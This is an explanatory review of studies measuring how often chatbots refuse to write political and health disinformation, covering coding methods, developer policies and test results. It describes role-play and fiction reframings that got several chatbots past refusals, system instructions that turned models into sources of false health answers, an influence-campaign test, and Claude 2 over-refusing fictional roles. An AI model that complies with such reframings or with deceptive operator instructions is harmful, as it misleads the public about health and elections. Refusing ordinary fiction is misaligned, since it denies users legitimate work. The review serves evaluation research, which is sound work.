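# How often chatbots refuse to write persuasive political and health misinformation

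## What does it mean for a chatbot's safety filter to activate?

A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines to do what the user asked. The companies that make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots train them to refuse some requests that could lead to harm, which may include requests for persuasive articles based on political or health falsehoods. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how often chatbots refuse these requests by writing a set of them, sending them to several models and sorting the replies. In published results, some models almost never refused, while others never produced the falsehood. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because of how the replies were sorted.

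Misinformation is false content in general, and disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a chatbot writes the text, the intent to deceive lies with the person who asked for it.

Researchers often call a visible refusal or warning a "safety-filter activation". The term covers two cases, though it suggests only the first. Some chatbots have a separate filter that is triggered when it detects harmful content. A model can also refuse without such a filter, because its developers trained it to.

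### How a refusal comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text. At that stage it can continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably do what it is asked. Given an instruction to write a news article, for example, it may write more instructions instead. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) tried models of this kind but dropped them because they were too erratic.

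Instruction tuning makes the model usable by training it further on requests paired with good answers. Each example adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to predict text, so that a helpful answer becomes the most likely text to follow a request. Safety fine-tuning works the same way, but its examples pair harmful requests with refusals or softened replies. Developers usually also have people or other models compare several replies to the same request, then train the model to make replies like the preferred one more likely.

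A model trained to refuse writes "I can't help with that" one word at a time, just as it would write a requested article. It picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and an article on the next. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, therefore collected three replies to every request. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models from 2019 to 2024. The oldest model that refused with any frequency was Llama 2, from July 2023. They attribute its refusals to safety-focused training that earlier models may have lacked.

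A platform filter is a program, separate from the model, run by the company that operates the chatbot. It can read the user's request before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user does. It is usually a classifier that only labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform decides what to do with unsafe text, such as showing a stock apology. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard filters on their own. They gave three successive versions 83,660 English requests for articles about false claims. The first version flagged 4.2% as unsafe, the second 6.1% and the third 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to a new category for defamation. This also helps to explain what the filter still misses, such as a false claim about national employment figures, which defames nobody and fits none of the other categories.

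A refusal by the model and a block by a filter look alike from outside. In both cases the tester gets a few sentences of apology, which the model may have written or a filter may have substituted for another response. Hidden instructions that the company adds to every conversation can also change the outcome. For this reason, Modi and colleagues, who tested six consumer chatbots through their public interfaces in November 2025, describe their results as the behaviour of models within their platforms, including filters.

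A 2023 comparison suggests that refusals depend partly on the product through which people use a model. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that GPT-4 wrote health disinformation when researchers used it through ChatGPT, but at first refused when they used it through Microsoft's Copilot. Twelve weeks later, it complied through Copilot too. This doesn't prove that a filter caused the initial refusals, because Microsoft may have run a differently tuned version of GPT-4.

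Researchers can isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a private machine. No company's filter is present, so any refusal must come from the model's training. Tests of consumer chatbots are closer to what a member of the public would encounter, but they don't show whether training or a filter caused a refusal.

### The 2023 study that set the method

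Much of the later work reuses requests, false claims or labels from Vykopal and colleagues. They took 20 false narratives from professional fact-checkers, four in each of five groups: COVID-19, other health subjects, the war in Ukraine, US elections and regional stories. The narratives included claims that vaccines cause autism and that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs. The first type of request gave the model only the narrative's title and asked for a news article supporting the narrative. The second type added a paragraph of context. Ten models each wrote three articles per narrative for each type of request, producing 120 texts per model and 1,200 in total.

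Two human coders answered seven questions about every text from seven of the models. Six questions were about quality and stance, such as how far the text supported the narrative. The seventh was about safety and had three possible answers: the model refused because the request was for disinformation, it wrote the article but added a disclaimer that the text was untrue or AI-generated, or it did neither. GPT-4 then answered the same questions about these texts and about texts that no human had coded from three newer models, one of which was GPT-4 itself. The table gives the counts out of 120 for every model in which either the human coders or GPT-4 found more than two cases.

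| Model | Refusals, human coders | Refusals, GPT-4 as coder | Disclaimers, human coders | Disclaimers, GPT-4 as coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 35 | 17 | 11 | 52 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, June 2023 version) | 3 | 2 | 12 | 23 |
| OPT-IML-Max 30B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Llama-2 70B | not coded | 42 | not coded | 24 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | not coded | 1 | not coded | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | not coded | 0 | not coded | 3 |

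Human coders found that Falcon refused 29% of the requests and ChatGPT refused 2.5%. The other five models they coded (three versions of GPT-3, OPT-IML-Max and Vicuna) never refused or warned. The texts agreed more strongly with the falsehood when the request included the paragraph of context.

Developers have long since replaced every model in the table, and ChatGPT changed even during the study. It refused or warned in 25 of 120 texts in a trial run in March 2023, compared with 15 in the final version. The procedure has lasted, and so has a difficulty the coders had with "balanced" articles, in which some models set out arguments for and against a plain falsehood. On the safety question, the coders marked such an article "neither" if it had no disclaimer, the same answer they gave for an article that backed the falsehood outright.

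### Six possible outcomes

Suppose a user asks for an article claiming that a city's tap water causes memory loss. In a refusal, the model explicitly declines. In a soft refusal, it writes something else without saying so, such as a neutral piece about water testing or an article that reports the claim and then debunks it. With a disclaimer, the model writes the requested article but adds a warning that the claim is false. In labelled compliance, it writes the manipulative text and identifies it as manipulation in the same reply, perhaps by introducing a paragraph as an example of scaremongering. In clean compliance, it provides only the article. Incoherent output is text that nobody could use because it breaks off, changes language or repeats the request.

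No study codes all six, and studies sometimes use the same word for different things. Leite and colleagues call clean compliance a "jailbreak", which elsewhere means a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Some of the requests behind their figures use no trick and simply ask for the article. Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, count only refusals as safety-filter activations, whereas Modi and colleagues count refusals, corrections and clear disclaimers as safe.

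"Soft refusal" is the least consistently defined term. Williams and colleagues use it for a reply that is deliberately more neutral than the user wanted, or that takes the opposite side. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, uses it for a reply that contains the requested manipulation but adds caveats heavy enough to undercut it. Kanke's requests are also different, since the user asks for a rhetorical fallacy, such as a personal attack, in answer to a claim that may be true or false. *DeflectBench* introduced labelled compliance as a separate outcome.

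| Study | Refusal | Soft refusal | Disclaimer | Labelled compliance | Clean compliance | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | refusal | "none of the above"; stance rated separately | disclaimer | no label | "none of the above" | quality rated separately |
| Williams and colleagues | refuse | soft-refuse | no label | no label | comply | incoherent |
| Zugecova and colleagues | safety filter | stance rated separately | no label | no label | no safety filter | "noise", checked separately |
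| Leite and colleagues | refusal | no label | disclaimer | no label | jailbreak | bad generation |
| Khan and colleagues | refused | no label | no label | no label | complied | no label |
| Modi and colleagues | safe | safe if it corrects the claim | safe | no label | disinformation | no label |
| Kanke | refusal | soft refusal | soft refusal, if substantial | fallacy labelled | clean compliance | no label |

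When a study has no label for a type of reply, those replies have to be counted under another label. For example, an article with a one-line warning presumably counts as "complied" in the study by Khan and colleagues, and could fit either of two classes in the one by Williams and colleagues.

A soft refusal may also have nothing to do with safety. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent replies came from the five oldest models, which were the least likely to have had any safety fine-tuning. A weak model asked for an angry post about a politician can produce a neutral one by accident, and the judge then has little basis for distinguishing that failure from a refusal caused by safety training.

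### One set of replies, several failure rates

In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, a model explicitly refuses 40, gives soft refusals to 15, and writes 20 articles with disclaimers and 25 without. If failure means an article without a disclaimer, as it does for Modi and colleagues and in the jailbreak rate of Leite and colleagues, the model fails 25% of the time. If failure means anything short of an explicit refusal, the same replies give a failure rate of 60%. Another researcher could reasonably count every usable article, with or without a disclaimer, and report 45%.

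Which of the three figures to use depends on whom the safeguard is meant to protect. The disclaimer does some good for a student who asks for the article out of curiosity, because the student reads the warning too. Someone running an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift opinion, deletes the warning before posting, and also the label in labelled compliance, at least where it sits on its own line. For measuring help to such a campaign, 45% is the most accurate figure, and 25% makes the model look safer than it is.

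Measured rates also depend on whether disclaimers count. In the human coding by Vykopal and colleagues, ChatGPT's safety filter activated in 2.5% of texts if only refusals count and in 12.5% if disclaimers count as well. Falcon's rate rises from 29% to 38%. Ranking models by refusals alone would therefore understate how often the filter activates in a model that tends to add disclaimers instead of refusing.

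Incoherent replies also complicate the count, because researchers can include them in the total or exclude them. Leite and colleagues report that Vicuna-1.5-7B had a jailbreak rate of 93.7% on requests that named a target audience, and that 30.1% of its replies were malformed. These figures are consistent only if the jailbreak rate excludes malformed replies. When they are included, about 66% of Vicuna's replies were well-formed articles, which is a better measure of its usefulness to a propagandist, while the 93.7% rate reflects its safety training.

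### Keyword searches, human coders and LLM judges

Once researchers have settled on a rule, they have to apply it to thousands of replies. A keyword search looks for stock phrases, such as a statement that the writer is an AI language model. Human coders read the replies and label them using written guidelines. An LLM judge is a language model that assigns each reply one label from a list. Leite and colleagues had 1.6 million texts to label, too many for people to read more than a sample.

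Researchers check a coding by having two coders label the same replies. The share on which they agree is easy to grasp but can mislead, because two coders who hardly read the texts would still agree often if one label dominated. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 40 of 100 replies as refusals. If they chose those replies at random, they would still agree on about 52 (16 that both call refusals and 36 that neither does). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

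Zugecova and colleagues used a keyword search and an LLM judge to identify texts that contained a refusal. The two methods agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89, but this does not show that either matches a human reader. They disagreed more on Falcon 40B, where the search found safety-filter messages in 16% of texts and the judge in 7%. This is probably because the search also catches a stock phrase in a text that goes on to comply, while the judge was instructed to look for a refusal to do the task.

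Human coders do not agree perfectly either. When people sorted a sample of 424 replies into four categories for Leite and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.77 across four languages, before a third coder settled the disagreements. Coding is easier and more reliable with only two labels, but they don't distinguish a refusal from a warning. Khan and colleagues found 97% raw agreement between people on whether a model had complied or refused, and the two reviewers for Modi and colleagues agreed on all 540 replies.

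The accuracy of LLM judges varies with the model and the task. In the first serious trial, by Vykopal and colleagues, the human coders agreed with each other on the safety question at a kappa of 0.82, but GPT-4 agreed with them at only 0.45. GPT-4 flagged 52 disclaimers in Falcon's texts where people found 11, and warnings in OPT-IML-Max's texts where people found none, but it missed half of the refusals overall. Later judges did better. Gemma-2-9B, which Leite and colleagues used as a judge although it was also one of the eight models under test, scored 0.85 on macro-F1, an average over the labels that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The judges that Khan and colleagues tried, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, each matched the human label about 90% of the time.

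Williams and colleagues report their judge's errors in the most useful form, giving recall and precision separately. They checked the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 100 replies they had labelled by hand. Its recall for refusals was 0.98, meaning it found 98% of the real ones. Its precision was 0.84, meaning 84% of the replies it called refusals were real ones. A judge with these error rates overcounts refusals, and if the same proportions held for the invented test above, it would count about 47 refusals where there were 40. The size of the error is uncertain because the check used only 100 replies, but overcounting refusals makes a safeguard look more effective than it is.

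In the same check, the judge's accuracy, which counts false alarms as well as misses, was 96% for the refusal label and 86% for the other labels. Dilution is harder to code than refusal in other studies too. Refusals are easy to recognise because they are short and formulaic, and Leite and colleagues noticed that models mostly wrote their safety statements in English even when the request called for Russian, Portuguese or Hindi. A coder can often stop after the first line. To recognise a diluted article, the coder must read all of it, imagine a full-strength version, and decide how much qualification is too much, which careful coders can disagree about.

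In Kanke, two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, coded almost 24,000 replies. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97 for refusals. For soft refusals it was only 0.45, even though they agreed on 94.7% of replies. Kappa was much lower than raw agreement because soft refusals were rare, at about 5% of replies. Two judges who each flagged 5% of replies at random would agree 90.5% of the time, nearly always that there was no soft refusal, so 94.7% is a modest improvement on chance.

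Kanke notes that kappa falls for rare labels and also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rarity, at 0.94. But the low kappa is the better guide for estimating how often models dilute a text. On these figures, both judges flagged the same reply only about 2.4% of the time, less than half of what each flagged on average. The judges may have disagreed partly because they saw the claim and the reply but not the request, which they needed to assess how far the reply fell short. Kanke had no human labels to settle which judge was right and treats the rates for these finer categories as provisional.

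## What do developers say their models should refuse?

A chatbot that writes a persuasive article on request fails its developer's own standard only if the developer meant it to refuse. Developers publish their intentions in usage policies and behaviour specifications. A usage policy sets rules for customers, and the company can suspend the account of anyone it catches breaking them. A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to follow it.

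OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November 2026, and a behaviour specification, the *Model Spec* (2025). Customers of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agree to the company's *Usage Policy*, whose current version dates from 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company terms. Anthropic also uses a long statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training Claude.

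Developers may want a model to fulfil a request even when the text could serve a purpose that their usage policy forbids. OpenAI, for example, bans political campaigning but wants ChatGPT to write a persuasive speech for a candidate when a user asks for one. Whether the speech breaks the ban depends on what the user does with it, which the model cannot detect. A study that counts a response as a failure whenever the text might serve a banned purpose will therefore penalise some responses that the developer would consider correct.

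Usage policies are much harder to enforce with open-weight models. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. People can run these models on their own machines without an OpenAI account, so OpenAI has no account to suspend if they break the rules.

### One-sided political writing

OpenAI wants its models to argue almost any side of a political question if a user asks. Its Model Spec says that refusing to argue that cities should cap buildings at three storeys, or that Stalin was a good leader, would be a violation. OpenAI's sample answer to the Stalin request makes the case but opens by noting that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. A coder in one of the studies described above might well record that opening as a disclaimer or a soft refusal, although it is what OpenAI asked for.

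OpenAI's usage policy limits political campaigning by scale, so text that is acceptable in a speech could be forbidden as a mass-produced post. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or to draft a speech or talking points that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts or social media posts at scale, or messages for separate groups of voters, even if a human reviews each one.

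Anthropic used to be stricter. In May 2024 it banned any use of Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue (Anthropic, 2024). It relaxed the rule in a revision that took effect on 15 September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Neowin, a technology news site, reported that the company had replaced the blanket ban with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, after feedback that the old rule got in the way of legitimate research and writing. The current policy has no general ban on campaigning, but customers may not invent supporters, hide who is paying for a message, or spread misleading information about candidates and policies.

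This change affects how to read older results. A Claude model that declined to write honest campaign copy in 2024 was acting in line with its developer's policy. The same reply today would be over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Claude's constitution also leaves room for advocacy. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by thezvi, highlights Anthropic's term "performative assertions", which covers playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character. Claude can write these without lying because the user knows it isn't giving its own view. But the same is true of a false article that a user has requested, so Claude's own honesty gives it little reason to refuse. The reason has to be the harm to people who later read the article without knowing where it came from.

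### False claims about voting and health

Anthropic is the most explicit about falsehoods. Its customers may not generate false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies, voting procedures or election security, and may not use deception to keep people from voting. A separate clause bans creating false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. Neither clause requires proof that the customer meant to deceive.

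Google's rule centers on intent. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars users from facilitating misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices "in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, and it also mentioned journalism and academic work when it announced them.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit election interference and "demobilization", or discouraging people from taking part in an election. They also prohibit deceit in general but have no clause specifically on false health claims. Using an article that promotes a fake cancer cure to deceive patients breaks OpenAI's rules, but it is less clear that writing the article does.

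Under the Model Spec's rule against lying, a model should not mislead the user or third parties by default, but users can override this with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is right to invent official statistics for a satirical news article. OpenAI adds that someone who uses a model's output to mislead others may be violating its usage policies, so it places much of the responsibility for this kind of request on the user. According to its release notes, OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

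The exceptions create the hard cases. Suppose three people ask for a news article claiming that a common vaccine causes infertility. One is a teacher who wants pupils to find the errors, another is a novelist whose character runs a fraudulent clinic, and the third plans to post the article on Facebook. The same text would serve all three. Google's rule separates them by purpose, but the model can judge purpose only from what they say, and the third can claim to be a teacher.

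Anthropic's policy is hard to apply here for a different reason. Its exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction appears in the clause on impersonation and fake personas, not in the health clause. Read literally, the health clause would forbid even the teacher's worksheet. Anthropic probably doesn't intend that, so Claude has to judge which requests the clause covers. Researchers have to make the same judgment when they decide which replies to count as failures.

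### Persuasion aimed at a named group

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from producing content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can turn it off. Its examples of requests to decline include a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities about the mayor and posts that use young Britons' money worries to stir up anti-government feeling.

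OpenAI's rule applies whether or not the content is true. A model following it would refuse to write an accurate letter urging 32-year-old Black men to support an abortion ban, but could write a one-sided speech on the same subject for a general audience. Campaigners often tailor honest messages to particular groups. OpenAI acknowledges that it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive.

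OpenAI applies its rule against tailored political persuasion even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is interested in AI policy asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should say that it can't tailor political persuasion to him, then offer information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for the other side. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

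OpenAI makes an exception that lets its models translate, paraphrase or correct restricted content that a user supplies, as long as they add nothing harmful. Restricted content includes targeted political manipulation. Read literally, the exception would let a model translate a manipulative letter that it should have refused to write. OpenAI argues that the extra risk is small because the user already has the text.

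These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention a change to this rule.

Anthropic has no comparable rule about the audience. It prohibits customers from spreading conspiratorial narratives meant to target a group and from building products that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions, but it allows honest appeals to a particular set of voters. The table shows how the three companies treat the four kinds of request, though for Google it covers only the rule on misinformation.

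| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided political essay | Permits it for a broad audience; bans mass campaign messaging | Permits it unless it misleads | No restriction unless it misleads |
| False claim about voting | Bans election interference, demobilization and deceit | Bans it explicitly | Bans it if the aim is to deceive |
| False medical claim written as fact | Bans deceit; no specific clause on health | Bans it explicitly | Bans it if it concerns a harmful practice and the aim is to deceive |
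| Persuasion aimed at a named group | Tells models to refuse if it is political and manipulative | Permits it unless it is deceptive or manipulative | No restriction unless it misleads |

The same test can therefore be fair to one developer and unfair to another. OpenAI's rules clearly call for refusing to write a targeted political message, whether or not its claims are false. The relevant rule covers only political views, so it does not apply to a targeted health falsehood.

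### OpenAI's decision on persuasion

OpenAI's reasons for restricting political persuasion have shifted. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to assess severe dangers from new capabilities before releasing a model. It would address persuasion through its terms of service instead. Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside the company, who asked not to be named, found the decision reasonable and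 noted that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release.

The researcher has a point, because the effect of propaganda depends heavily on who sees it and how often, and a laboratory test captures little of that. But terms of service are also limited, since they mostly let a company act after someone has started to misuse the model. The decision is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation in 2024 that it needed to learn more about persuasion. The company now says instead that it limits campaigning to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

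Members of the public don't entirely agree with OpenAI about how its models should respond. OpenAI compared people's preferences between responses with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced from the Model Spec, and the two matched about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The first and last of these areas overlap with misinformation.

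### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (24 April 2026) gives the most detailed results from a developer. Anthropic wrote 300 harmful requests about elections, including attempts to obtain misinformation, and paired them with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model passed if it declined a harmful request or complied with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 99.8%, or all but one.

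The pairing makes this a better test than a count of refusals, because a model that refused everything or nothing would score 50%. But Anthropic chose the prompts and set the standard for an appropriate response, and it doesn't explain how it scored a diluted article or one with a warning at the top. A nearly perfect score may also mean that the harmful requests were easy to recognise. It is weak evidence of how a model would handle requests that sound like ordinary journalism, or requests about health.

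The scores were lower when Anthropic made the task more realistic. It simulated conversations in which someone tries to run an influence operation over several turns, using fake personas, invented content or deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic does not say how many conversations it simulated. It notes that its deployed products have additional monitoring and standing instructions to the model, which should reduce the risk further.

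A persistent user may still succeed against a model with a 94% pass rate. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). At a 90% pass rate, the chance would be about 65%. These figures are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A model that detects a scheme once will probably detect it again, but a real operator can learn from each refusal and change the request.

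Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without a human prompting each step. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

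OpenAI has published less about refusals. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, last updated 20 October) describes the company's rules, monitoring and work against covert influence operations, but gives no prompt counts or pass rates for attempted misuse. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of evaluations that OpenAI uses to test how closely its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. OpenAI says that the Model Spec is partly a target and that its models do not yet follow it perfectly.

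*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested how well 16 models from six developers followed written rules for model behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Claude's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, averaged 79% but scored lower on the rule against political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better on the rules about presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals. On political topics, they seem to have followed rules to help more reliably than rules to decline.

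## How often do chatbots write health falsehoods on request?

Between 27 and 30 November 2025, Modi and colleagues sent 90 requests for health falsehoods to each of six consumer chatbots, using the default settings and starting a new conversation each time. Depending on the chatbot, the share of requests that produced a falsehood ranged from zero to almost three-quarters. The requests concerned six false claims: that sunscreen causes cancer, that sugar causes cancer, that an alkaline diet cures cancer, that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and that genetically modified foods are a tool of population control.

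A third of the requests asked for the text directly, a third gave the model a role to play (characterisation), and a third said the text was for a work of fiction (fictionalisation). The table shows how many replies presented the claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

| Platform (model) | Direct, of 30 | Characterisation, of 30 | Fictionalisation, of 30 | Total, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
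| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 (63%) | 10 (33%) | 25 (83%) | 54 (60%) |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 (100%) | 28 (93%) | 58 (64%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 (47%) | 21 (70%) | 25 (83%) | 60 (67%) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 (47%) | 28 (93%) | 24 (80%) | 66 (73%) |

Across all six platforms, 238 of the 540 replies (44%) were disinformation by this definition. ChatGPT and Claude produced none, which is impressive but doesn't prove that they never fail. A platform with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a 6% chance of getting through 90 independent requests without a failure. Some of the two platforms' replies may also have been articles with disclaimers, which counted as safe. Modi and colleagues describe both platforms as refusing consistently, which suggests that there were few such articles, but they don't give separate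 counts.

Copilot failed 60 times and ChatGPT never did, although both run on OpenAI's models. As with GPT-4 in 2023, a different model version or Microsoft's own filters could explain the gap.

### Why one wording is not enough

When users asked directly, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude tied for writing the fewest falsehoods, and Grok wrote the most. But Gemini wrote the falsehood in 58 of the 60 cases where the user reframed the request, so it failed slightly more often than Grok over the whole test. Modi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's safeguards responded mainly to how the user phrased a request, and that refusals of direct requests can make a chatbot seem safer than it is.

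Testing only characterisation would have been misleading because Grok would have looked much safer than Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI. It was the only one of the four that complied less often when asked to play a role. If only fictionalisation had been tested, the four would have looked about equally safe.

The overall failure rates also depend on the mix of wordings. Modi and colleagues gave the three wordings equal weight, which is reasonable for a test but doesn't reflect how often users type each one. If direct requests had made up more than about 38% of the total, and the two reframings had split the rest evenly, Gemini would have had a lower overall failure rate than Grok.

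For a user willing to rephrase a request, the wording that works best matters more than the average. With the most effective wording for each chatbot, Gemini wrote health falsehoods 100% of the time, Meta AI 93%, and Copilot and Grok 83% each. Gemini's 0% rate for direct requests applies only to users who ask plainly and don't try another wording.

### Changes since 2023

The requests came from an earlier test by Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), reported in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*. In September 2023, they asked five chatbots for blog posts about sunscreen and the alkaline diet. The posts were to include made-up testimonials, and each request named one of four audiences, such as parents or people with a recent cancer diagnosis. Each chatbot received 40 direct requests, and any that refused all 40 received another 80 that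 added a role or a fictional purpose.

Three chatbots wrote 113 of the 120 posts without the requests being reframed. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, produced 37 of them in 23 minutes. Copilot and Claude refused every request, including the reframed ones. Menz and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale in December 2023, with five requests per claim. The table shows both rounds alongside the direct requests from 2025.

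| Platform | September 2023, direct requests | December 2023, same two claims | November 2025, direct requests on six claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 (GPT-4) | Complied only after reframing (GPT-4) | 0 of 30 (GPT-5.1) |
| Bard, later Gemini | 37 of 40 (PaLM 2) | Complied with direct requests (Gemini Pro) | 0 of 30 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 (GPT-4) | Complied with direct requests (GPT-4) | 14 of 30 (GPT-5) |
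| Claude | 0 of 40 (Claude 2) | Never complied (Claude 2) | 0 of 30 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Meta's Llama | 36 of 40 (Llama 2, through HuggingChat) | Complied with direct requests (Llama 2) | 14 of 30 (Llama 4, through Meta AI) |

ChatGPT seems to have improved the most, though the table probably exaggerates the change. In September 2023 it added disclaimers to 37 of its 40 posts, saying that the content was fictional or advising readers to check with a doctor. Menz and colleagues still counted these posts as disinformation, and noted that the disclaimers came after the references, where a user could easily find and delete them. Under the rule that Modi and colleagues used in 2025, ChatGPT's 2023 score could have been as low as 3 of 40. Even so, ChatGPT has improved if it now refuses outright.

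Modi and colleagues also class Gemini as improved, but it improved only at refusing direct requests. In the winter of 2023–24, Gemini Pro refused to write that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 or that sugar causes cancer, even when Menz and colleagues reframed the request. In November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro complied with all 30 characterisation requests, which also covered these three claims. Gemini had become worse at refusing reframed requests, at least on these subjects.

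Modi and colleagues single out Copilot as having got worse, from refusing every direct request in 2023 to complying with almost half. The change happened within the first twelve weeks, and by December 2023 Copilot was already writing false posts about sunscreen, the alkaline diet, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine on direct request. Menz and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed Copilot on purpose.

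Llama's direct failure rate fell from 90% to 47%, but the two figures are hard to compare because the website and most of the claims differed. The choice of claims can change the rate a lot. In December 2023, Llama 2 wrote the sunscreen and diet posts when asked directly but refused the one about vaccines and autism even after reframing. Llama 4 was probably less strict about vaccines than Llama 2, since it gave only two safe replies to the 30 characterisation requests across all six claims.

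Claude again refused every request. Menz and colleagues had used Claude 2 through Poe, a service that offers models from several companies, so they checked whether Poe was blocking the requests. Claude 2 gave similar refusals on Anthropic's own site, and Llama 2 wrote the falsehoods through Poe, which suggests that the refusals came from the model. Claude 2 also told the researchers that it could not take on fictional roles, a restriction that would also hinder novelists with legitimate requests. Neither study tested harmless requests, so we don't know how often Claude would have refused them.

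Menz and colleagues reported the September failures to the companies through their official channels, asked them to confirm receipt and wrote again after seven days. After four weeks, the developers of the three chatbots that had written the posts had not replied. Anthropic and Poe replied, although Claude had not written any of the posts. None of the developers had a public register of reported problems or published details of how they fixed them. When the researchers retested in December, all three chatbots could still produce the same falsehoods. ChatGPT now needed a reframed request, but because OpenAI did not reply, it is unknown whether the report led to that change.

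### When the operator gives the instruction

In all these tests, the user asked for the falsehood. A chatbot can also mislead a user who wants the truth, if the business operating it has told it to. Businesses can build chatbots on a developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to the model. They can add hidden instructions to every conversation.

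In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used system instructions to tell five models, all released in 2024, to give convincing but incorrect answers about health. They asked each model ten questions, twice each. The questions were ordinary ones, such as whether vaccines are safe and how HIV spreads. The ASCO Post reprinted them in full in *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*.

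| Model | False answers, of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 (100%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 (100%) |
| Grok Beta | 20 (100%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 (40%) |

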